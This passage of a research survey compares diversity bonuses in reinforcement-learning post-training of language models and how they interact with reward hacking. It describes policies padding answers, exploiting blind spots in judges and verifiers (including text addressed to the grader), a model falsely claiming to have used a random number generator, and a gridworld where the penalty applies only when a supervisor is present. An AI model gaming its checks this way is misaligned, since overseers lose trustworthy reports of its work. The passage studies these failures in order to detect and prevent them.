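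Li and colleagues argue that multiplying the quality and diversity scores saves the developer from reconciling their scales and tuning a weight. They are right about the scales, but the zero point of the quality score still partly determines how much diversity counts, as a weight would. The formula normalises only the diversity score, so it does not guard against negative quality scores.

### Where Darling's gains come from

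The writing and instruction-following experiments used two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and 10,000 prompts from real conversations. In the table, AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate on general instructions, Arena-Hard is a win rate on creative writing, and EQ-Bench is a rating for creative writing. The last column counts the different meanings in a set of sampled answers on the NoveltyBench test.

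| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

The quality results come from judges that played no part in training, so Darling didn't merely raise its own reward model's scores. The count of distinct meanings is less independent of training, because NoveltyBench's classifier and Darling's own classifier learned from the same set of human judgements and may share errors.

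Unlike the GRPO baseline, Darling also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A further experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model separates the two changes.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard writing | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only, with division | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity, with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
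| Quality × diversity, without division | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

More than half of the 6.4-point gain on AlpacaEval comes from dropping the division, and the bonus adds between 2.6 and 2.9 points. On Arena-Hard writing, either change alone gives nearly the full gain. The bonus produces most of the increase in distinct meanings, although it works much better without the division.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of dividing by the standard deviation by modeling each reward as true quality plus noise. When the true qualities in a group are close together, most of the spread in rewards is noise, and the division scales it up to match the spread in every other group. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 without error has no such noise. In their mathematics experiments with GRPO, removing the division left average pass@1 at about 23.5% and pass@128 at 53.4%.

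Multiplying quality by diversity seems to matter less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. When the researchers standardised the two and added them instead, the model scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, two points below Darling. Its score of 69.2% on Arena-Hard writing and its 5.23 distinct meanings were both close to Darling's results. On Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts, Darling scored 31.1%, addition 32.7% and quality-only GRPO 33.9%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that the bonus helped on those prompts.

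Darling did help when the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 over four competition benchmarks rose from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9%, and pass@128 rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@128 rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. The paper reports a pass@1 gain of 1.9 points for that model, but the scores in its appendix show a gain of 3.9 points. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

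### Rewarding the spread of a whole group

A known weakness of average pairwise distance is that a policy can score well by producing two tight clusters of answers far apart. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a determinant instead. Its method, DQO, uses a text encoder to turn each of k answers into a vector of length 1, then builds a matrix L from the dot products of these vectors. The determinant of L is the squared volume that the vectors span.

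For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0.75 when c is 0.5 and 0.19 when c is 0.9. For four answers in two tight clusters, it is close to zero however far apart the clusters are, because the vectors within each cluster nearly coincide. Darling is less affected by this problem than a continuous distance would be, because its classifier gives every pair either 0 or 1. Under Darling, eight answers in two clusters of four score 0.57 each, while eight different answers score 1 each.

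Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which a model recommends a city to visit. Out of 100 samples, the model trained with GRPO recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average pairwise distance, two cities accounted for 85 of the recommendations. With the determinant, the model recommended 11 cities, although Budapest still made up 45 of the 100.

The basic objective for a group is

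Σ r(yᵢ) + α log det(L),

together with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity when two answers are nearly identical, so the practical version adds the identity matrix I to L. Answer i then earns its reward plus

α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without that answer.

The logarithm is at most log 2, or 0.69, because the vectors have length 1. An answer reaches this limit when its vector is at right angles to all the others. The paper proves a looser bound of log(1 + k), or 1.61 for groups of four. If all four answers are identical, the logarithm is log 1.25, or 0.22. Training divides rewards by an observed maximum, so the top reward is about 1. At α = 1, moving from complete repetition to complete novelty adds at most 0.47, just under half the top reward.

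The weight on the identity matrix changes this exchange rate, even at a fixed α. If that weight is 0.1 instead of 1, the logarithm ranges from −2.02 to 0.10, so complete novelty is worth 2.1. On Dolly, an instruction-following dataset, this change cut the average reward of a single answer from 6.56 to 3.44 and raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96. Chen and colleagues also conclude that a low identity weight makes the objective favour diversity.

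In the main comparison on Dolly, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on reward alone scored 5.65 for a single answer and 8.39 for the best of ten, compared with 5.92 and 8.74 with DQO. The single-answer gain is hard to trust, because the paper elsewhere gives 6.56 for the same DQO setting. On the school word problems in GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@10 was 87.9% with GRPO and 91.2% with DQO, while its pass@1 was 76.8% with GRPO and 76.3% with DQO.

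The best α also depended on the task. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered the single-answer reward on Dolly from 5.92 to 5.42. On GSM8K, α = 5 gave the highest scores of any value tested, 77.7% at pass@1 and 93.3% at pass@10. Scaling the rewards to a common maximum evidently doesn't make one α suitable for both tasks.

### Padding and the advantage of scoring the whole answer

Preference rewards have an advantage over a check of the final result because a preference model scores the whole answer. Chen and colleagues first tried DQO on GSM8K with a reward for the correct final number. The policy learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, such as a second, unrelated problem. This text changed the answer's vector without affecting the task reward.

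They next multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The policy then padded its answers with text that sounded relevant. For example, after calculating the length of a man's breaks at work, it invented and solved a problem about walking his dog. The padding disappeared when they used a reward model to judge the entire answer.

Li and colleagues found similar padding when they replaced Darling's classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics, the policy switched languages or followed its final answer with remarks about how hard the problem was and what it had learned. Pass@1 fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a bonus.

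The same word-level measure worked much better with a preference reward. The policy trained with it scored 53.8% on AlpacaEval, close to Darling, and 71.9% on Arena-Hard writing, above Darling. But it produced only 3.59 distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, compared with Darling's 5.49. The preference model seems to have discouraged irrelevant text, while the policy still earned much of the bonus by varying its wording.

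### Quality thresholds and a split penalty

A cut-off is the nearest equivalent of a gate for preference scores. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), uses one to build training pairs. It selects the most diverse answer from the high-scoring group as the preferred one and the least diverse answer from the low-scoring group as the rejected one. The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues note that the paper's diversity measures rely on surface features, such as word counts or the probability the model assigned to the answer.

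Above the cut-off, small differences in quality no longer matter, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much quality to give up there for more diversity. Noise in the scores is still a problem. With normally distributed noise, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation of the noise below the cut-off still passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the method favours it if it is the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group.

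Li and colleagues tested this method on their 8-billion-parameter model. It produced 4.34 distinct meanings, about twice as many as GRPO, but scored 43.5% on AlpacaEval, against 48.7% for GRPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off, because direct preference optimisation is also a different training algorithm from GRPO.

Another approach changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. This penalty, the KL divergence, is the sum of two terms:

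KL(π‖π₀) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log π₀(y).

The first term is the negative of the policy's entropy. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the policy writes answers to which the reference model π₀ assigns low probability. Ordinary training gives both terms the same coefficient. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to this penalty. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient.

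With coefficient a on entropy and c on cross-entropy, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(c/a) · exp(r(y)/a).

This has the same form as the optimum in Gai and colleagues' analysis of a bonus on every answer, with c/a in place of 1 − γ/κ. Setting c below a therefore spreads probability more evenly among equally good answers, but it also raises the probability of bad answers that the reference model rarely writes.

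### Two bonuses that lowered win rates

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested two bonuses on short fiction. In their main method, a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter starting model compares the policy's stories in pairs, using one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training adds a criterion every 100 steps, and the newest criterion gets half the total weight.

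The first bonus rewards stories with unusual internal representations. The second, a "usefulness" bonus, draws on theories that treat learning as compression. Both are standardised and have a weight of λ = 0.1.

If the bonus is standardised within the group, a weight of 0.1 gives it a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly a third to a half of that of the win rates. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of win rates is at most 0.33, when the judge ranks every story consistently, and would be about 0.19 if the judge chose at random on a single criterion. The algorithm doesn't divide the total reward by its standard deviation, so this proportion carries over to the advantages.

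The win rates below are against the model before training, as judged by GPT-5.2. Creative Writing V3 and FictionBench compare pairs of stories, while LechMazur scores each story against a list of criteria.

| Training | Creative Writing V3 | FictionBench | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 69.3% | 73.9% | 80.9 |
| Representation bonus | 48.9% | 60.0% | 82.2 |
| Both bonuses | 51.1% | 66.0% | 82.3 |

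The paper's claim that the bonuses "sometimes offer strong gains" is hard to reconcile with these results. The bonuses slightly raised the LechMazur score but eliminated almost all of the trained model's advantage over the starting model on Creative Writing V3. Some of that drop may be chance, because changing only the order of the criteria produced win rates from 51.4% to 72.1% on that benchmark. The reordered runs varied less on FictionBench, from 73.9% to 81.0%, so the declines there are less likely to be chance.

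The bonuses may have carried too much weight relative to the preference signal, or they may have led the policy to stories that the frozen judge overrated. The training reward for these runs would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Whether preference training reduces useful diversity

GRPO cut the number of distinct meanings from 5.28 to 2.08 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This drop may overstate the loss of useful diversity, because the original count includes meanings from answers too poor to use. Researchers disagree over whether preference training reduces diversity partly because some count every answer and others count only those above a quality threshold.

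Suppose an untrained model's ten answers contain five ideas, with two answers each, and each answer has a 20% chance of being good enough to use. Each idea then has a 36% chance of appearing in at least one usable answer, so the expected number of usable ideas is 1.8. After training, the ten answers contain only two ideas, but 90% of answers are good enough to use, so the expected number of usable ideas is 2.0. Training has slightly increased useful diversity while cutting total diversity by more than half.

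The result reverses with a lower quality threshold. If 60% of the untrained model's answers are good enough, it provides 4.2 usable ideas, while the trained model still provides about two. Preference training is therefore most likely to increase useful diversity when the starting model rarely writes an acceptable answer, and to reduce it when the starting model was already good.

Counting distinct answers also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Shypula and colleagues (2025) treat two programs as equivalent if they produce the same output on every test input. Advice and fiction have no comparable test, so both the quality threshold and the count of distinct ideas depend on fallible models.

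A method with higher raw diversity can do worse even when a system keeps only the best of several answers. Chen and colleagues compared DQO with an entropy-based method on Dolly. The entropy method had a larger share of distinct four-word sequences (0.75 against 0.69), but its best of ten answers scored 7.70, compared with 8.74 for DQO and 8.39 for training on reward alone. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they could partly reflect errors in that model that training exploited.

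Li and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that a bonus can increase useful diversity. They varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and measured quality with a reward model that they hadn't used in training. Darling combined quality and distinct meanings better than GRPO at both model sizes, but they caution that this reward model is also vulnerable to reward hacking.

### Does a bonus lead to errors in the preference model?

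Motwani and colleagues analyse a judge choosing between two answers from the policy. The expected gain in true quality over a single answer is μν, where μ is the average quality difference between two answers and ν measures how much better than chance the judge ranks them, giving more weight to larger differences. They prove that a small, idealised training step improves quality in proportion to this product.

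A diversity bonus can raise μ by making the answers differ more in quality, but it can also lower ν if the judge is less reliable on unusual answers. Suppose μ is 0.2 and the judge is right 75% of the time however large the difference, so ν is 0.25 and the gain is 0.05. If a bonus raises μ to 0.3 but reduces the judge's accuracy to 60%, ν falls to 0.1 and the gain to 0.03. If accuracy falls below 50%, training makes the answers worse.

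Darling's sample outputs include a possible case of this. Before Darling training, the 70-billion-parameter model chose 53 all four times when asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. After training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of the answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which the experiment hadn't given it. When asked for a single shop and no reasoning, the trained model suggested more varied shops than before but added long justifications. The reward model may have favoured such details. The paper doesn't show answers to these prompts from GRPO without the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus contributed.

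In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show how to separate real gains from those that come from exploiting the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a language-model judge decided which criteria an answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies checked the results but never supplied the training reward.

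The exploitation rate is computed every 25 steps from the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous check. It is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes this a conservative estimate.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
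| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end. Exploitation under the weak judge rose in the same way for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

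Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In these groups, the judge had either credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related idea as the required one. The proportions barely changed with training, the subject or the judge. A policy can gain reward from these errors with answers that differ widely in content, so a bonus for varied meanings wouldn't necessarily discourage it from doing so.

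A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so adding material usually raised the score. This limits the protection against padding that Chen and colleagues observed. A preference reward may discourage adding an unrelated problem but favour extra text that looks relevant.

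The paper also proposes a check that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check compares the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It might be less reliable with an entropy or surprise bonus, because those bonuses change the policy's probabilities directly.

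Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a diversity bonus, and none of the bonus experiments described here measured an exploitation rate, so these results don't show whether a bonus makes a policy more likely to exploit a preference model. A direct test would be to train policies with and without the bonus against the same weak judge, then compare their exploitation rates at equal training reward. The panel would also need to compare the answers without a rubric, because a bonus could encourage errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

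## How a policy comes to exploit a verifier, and where a bonus enters

A policy exploits a verifier when it learns to repeat a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A diversity bonus can change how often the policy tries such answers and how strongly the update reinforces them when they are accepted, but it doesn't change which ones the verifier accepts. Both effects matter most when the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

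### Random and systematic verifier errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on the prompt and the content of the answer, as when a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error because the content that triggered it once will trigger it again.

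Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how random verifier errors affect training with GRPO. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. On average, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore improves the policy if J is positive, makes it worse if J is negative, and on average does neither if J is zero. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6, so its errors slow learning but don't reverse it. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Python tasks, the switch between improving and getting worse occurred at J = 0, as the theory predicts.

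Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured this tolerance with an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group with a fixed probability, redrawn each time the prompt came up. An inversion reverses every advantage in the group, so at an error rate of 20% the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Up to that rate, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs, although the confidence interval at 20% included a loss as large as 2.9 points. Inverting individual answers did more harm than inverting whole groups. Plesner and colleagues note that the experiments don't model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

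Egashira and colleagues built such blind spots into a verifier for decimal arithmetic. When it accepted answers that were only close, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. Accuracy also levelled off when the verifier accepted any answer that opened with a certain polite word, because the policy added the word and kept calculating properly. When the verifier instead accepted any answer with the name of a programming language, the policy wrote code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the programming language, compared with 85.6% for a verifier without blind spots.

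To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. They tested three-word phrases that each appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's answers. Among triggers with a negative conditional advantage, the more common ones caused collapse, while the rarer ones faded before they did damage. A diversity bonus might weaken this protection by keeping rare behaviour in use.

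A systematic error does the most damage when it changes the order of the answers, because GRPO compares them with each other. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A separate program calculated exactly which features of the request mattered. One flawed verifier checked only whether the features the policy cited were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the training reward reached 0.940. With the exact reward, the true score rose to 0.871. Another verifier confused related features but did little or no harm, because it mostly kept the answers in the right order. The padding flaw did damage in all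 ten replications, though the amount varied.

### Exposure and the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which systematic error a policy will exploit first. Their predictor is exposure:

exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts that pattern. Exposure, which depends on both, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step.

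In one study, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a language-model judge that compared each answer with a reference. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 patterns that contain no real mathematical work, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims of correctness and text addressed to the grader, on 471 problems. Several judges accepted some patterns on more than half the problems, even though they graded the policy's ordinary answers with at least 93% accuracy.

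The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three seeds so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. This let them vary the policy's propensity to produce each pattern independently of the judge's false-positive rate.

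The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. Four judges each supervised six runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Three other judges supervised nine runs in total on hard problems, and the last three runs used a policy without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of its wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive checks.

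Lyu and colleagues did ten additional runs to test predictions they had recorded before training. In six of them, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples and for which exposure disagreed with either propensity or the false-positive rate. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern. The table gives the number of runs in which each predictor correctly predicted the first exploited pattern.

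| Predictor | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The onset step was proportional to exposure to the power −1.03, so doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before onset. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by then. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92. Among the seeded runs on hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 where some pattern reached that level and in none of the eight where no pattern did.

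In these results, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was 93.3% accurate but accepted the main patterns less often, and the policy exploited it in only one run. When the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated a main run, another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

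Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit becomes common. In six runs, a second pattern later met the threshold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once an exploit makes up most of a group, another pattern becomes more frequent only if its average reward is higher than the exploit's.

### Why hard prompts made exploitation possible

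Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 didn't take hold.

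GRPO's normalisation gives an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, because fewer of the other answers in its group succeed. Rejections matter too. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers and a share f of answers with a given pattern, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With f = 0.6, this expression is +1.0 on a hard problem where q = 0.2 and −0.1 on an easy one where q = 0.65, so the same pattern gains on hard problems and loses on easy ones. Multiplying the expression by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

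Dropping the division by the standard deviation would narrow the gap, but an accepted exploit would still get about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

### How far the exposure results extend

The evidence comes from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned checkpoints. Seeding also gave the policy short, ready-made exploits, which are easy to reinforce because each one is the whole answer. This may explain why patterns with a propensity of a few percent took over here, while rare harmful phrases faded in the arithmetic experiments, where each phrase was a small part of a long answer.

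Naturally occurring errors can behave differently. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 beginner programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or roughly a hundred generated tests per task. Some wrong programs passed the original tests every time they appeared. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the rewarded programs suspected of being false positives were confirmed to be wrong.

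Yet the false positives didn't become more common over 400 steps, or when the run was extended to 800. On new tasks, the two versions differed by 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The verifier's errors were systematic, but no single trick worked across tasks. The total false-positive rate can therefore be high while the exposure of every repeatable exploit stays low.

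### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for the growth of hacks, meaning wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their theory assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of average reward. Let q now be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. This share grows if

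(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The first term measures leakage. It is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the gradients stay the same, because hacks contribute more to the update when they are more common.

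The condition is simple for a toy policy with a separate adjustable score for every answer. Let c_H be the chance that two randomly chosen hacks are identical, and c_G the same chance for correct answers. The hacked share then grows if

q·c_H > (1 − q)·c_G.

With one hack and one correct answer, the hack must make up more than half of accepted answers before its share grows. With ten equally common correct answers instead, c_G is 0.1 and the threshold falls to 9%, because the hack's reinforcement all goes to one answer while the reinforcement for correct answers is split among ten. Making only the correct answers more varied would lower the threshold further. In a language model, correct solutions share parameters and can reinforce each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.

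Moya and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the starting share of hacks in a small simulation. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a 500-million-parameter language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The fine-tuned model already copied this hint in some answers before GRPO. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

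The same paper proves that training records can't reveal this kind of failure if the verifier is their only source of information about correctness, because the prompts, answers and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no correction based on these records alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A diversity score calculated from the answers adds no information about correctness, so no bonus weight can provide this guarantee. Independent checks can help. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, correctness reached 95.2%.

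### How a bonus could bring exploitation forward

Suppose a pattern has a propensity of 0.1% and the verifier accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 samples per step, its exposure is 256 × 0.001 × 0.6, or about 0.15. Propensity would have to rise 12.5-fold, to 1.25%, for exposure to reach 1.92, the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs. At its original propensity, the pattern would earn about 46 rewards in 300 steps, far fewer than the 234 or more that preceded exploitation in those runs. A longer run could make up some of the difference, so 1.92 isn't a fixed safety limit.

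If rejected answers can earn a bonus, it can make the policy more likely to produce a pattern before the verifier has ever accepted it. On problems where each answer has a 20% chance of acceptance, 17% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer. In those groups, an answer with no mathematical work may be the least like the others, and normalisation turns even a small bonus into a large advantage. An entropy term could have a similar effect on short patterns, which may depend on only one or two unlikely tokens.

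Surprise scores averaged over tokens also favour short exploits. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.1% has a total surprise of 6.9, or 2.3 per token. Ordinary solutions are hundreds of tokens long, and most of those tokens are predictable, so their average is usually much lower.

A gated bonus adds no reward for the pattern until the verifier accepts it. At an exposure of 0.15, the first acceptance would come after about seven steps on average. The bonus can then increase the reinforcement from each acceptance, an effect that exposure doesn't measure. No experiment has shown whether any of these bonuses can raise an exploit's propensity 12.5-fold.

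### How a gated bonus rewards false positives

A gated bonus also rewards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a group of eight has four rejected answers, three accepted genuine solutions with a diversity score of 0.2 each, and one accepted exploit with a score of 0.9. With λ = 0.5, each genuine solution gets a total reward of 1.1 and the exploit gets 1.45. The "early group" columns show the resulting advantages.

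| Answer | Early group, no bonus | Early group, λ = 0.5 | Late group, no bonus | Late group, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, accepted | +1.00 | +0.84 | +0.38 | +1.12 |
| Exploit, accepted | +1.00 | +1.42 | +0.38 | +0.24 |
| Rejected | −1.00 | −0.98 | −2.65 | −2.53 |

Without the bonus, the exploit and the genuine solutions have the same advantage because the verifier gives them the same reward. With the bonus, the exploit's advantage is 1.69 times that of the genuine solutions, so training favors the wrong answer. At λ = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.14, so a small weight limits the effect in mixed groups like this one.

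The bonus could also remove the protection that easy prompts provide. Suppose the verifier accepts five of the other seven answers in a group, each with a diversity score of 0.2, and accepts the exploit 60% of the time. Without a bonus, the exploit's average advantage is −0.17, so the policy learns to avoid it. At λ = 0.5, the average rises to +0.16 and the update favours the exploit. At λ = 0.1, the average is still negative (−0.09).

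### What happens once the exploit is common

The effect reverses if the score measures dissimilarity within the group. The late group in the table contains six copies of the exploit, one accepted genuine solution and one rejected answer. The copies now resemble each other, so each has a diversity score of 0.2, while the genuine solution scores 0.9. The bonus nearly triples the genuine solution's advantage and reduces the exploit's by more than a third.

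The reversal is stronger when the verifier accepts the whole group. This should be common after a takeover, because a deterministic verifier gives identical answers to the same prompt the same verdict. Without a bonus, a group of seven accepted exploits and one genuine solution provides no signal. With a bonus, its weight λ cancels, so the genuine solution gets +2.65 and each exploit gets −0.38 even when λ is small.

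The bonus can slow the shift toward an exploit only while the policy still produces genuine solutions. Once these are rare, most groups won't contain any. The bonus also rewards any accepted answer that differs from the rest, including a second exploit, so the policy might move between several exploits instead of returning to the task.

The bonus also adds more to a rare exploit's lead in average reward than it takes away once the exploit is common. Suppose an exploit passes 60% of the time and a genuine attempt 20%, so the exploit leads by 0.40 without a bonus. At λ = 0.5, with the diversity scores above, the lead grows to 0.65 while the exploit is rare and is still 0.37 once it is common. Even if copies of the exploit earned no bonus and genuine solutions earned the maximum, λ would have to exceed 2 to eliminate the lead. Any stronger effect against the exploit would have to come from GRPO's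 normalisation in groups where the verifier accepts every answer.

The reversal depends on a score that falls as the exploit spreads, so a score based on surprise under a frozen model wouldn't produce it. If the exploit kept a score of 0.9 in the late group and the genuine solution scored 0.2, their advantages would be +0.47 and −0.26, and the bonus would speed up the exploit's spread. Removing a bonus partway through training, the schedule that worked best for CDE's perplexity bonus, could mean that the bonus helps the exploit spread early but is gone by the time it would have slowed that spread.

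A gated bonus on within-group dissimilarity should therefore lead to an earlier onset followed by a slower takeover. This prediction is inferred and still needs testing, because Lyu and colleagues trained without a diversity bonus. Their design with two seeded patterns could test it by comparing training with and without the bonus, using the same starting checkpoints and judge. If the onset came no earlier with the bonus, or the takeover was just as fast, that would count against the prediction.

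## Experiments on exploration and reward hacking

Researchers have two opposed hypotheses about how exploration affects reward hacking. The discovery hypothesis is that a policy that explores more finds exploits it would otherwise have missed. The escape hypothesis is that exploration helps a policy already stuck on an exploit to keep trying other answers until it finds one that does the task. If exploration made hacking start earlier but take over more slowly, both hypotheses would be partly right. Researchers have tested parts of each, but mostly with prompts, sampling temperature or token entropy instead of a bonus on whole answers.

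### Gridworlds in which the exploit is the nearest reward

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) test the escape hypothesis most directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid-based tasks, for language models. At each step the policy reads a text picture of the grid, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four moves. Nothing in the prompt explains the goal or the rewards. The policy trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designer wanted.

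They used GRPO, with groups of four and at most 50 moves per episode, to train models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two of the tasks contain an exploit:

- In Boat Race, the policy earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can also step back and forth over one tile.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a penalised tile. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present.

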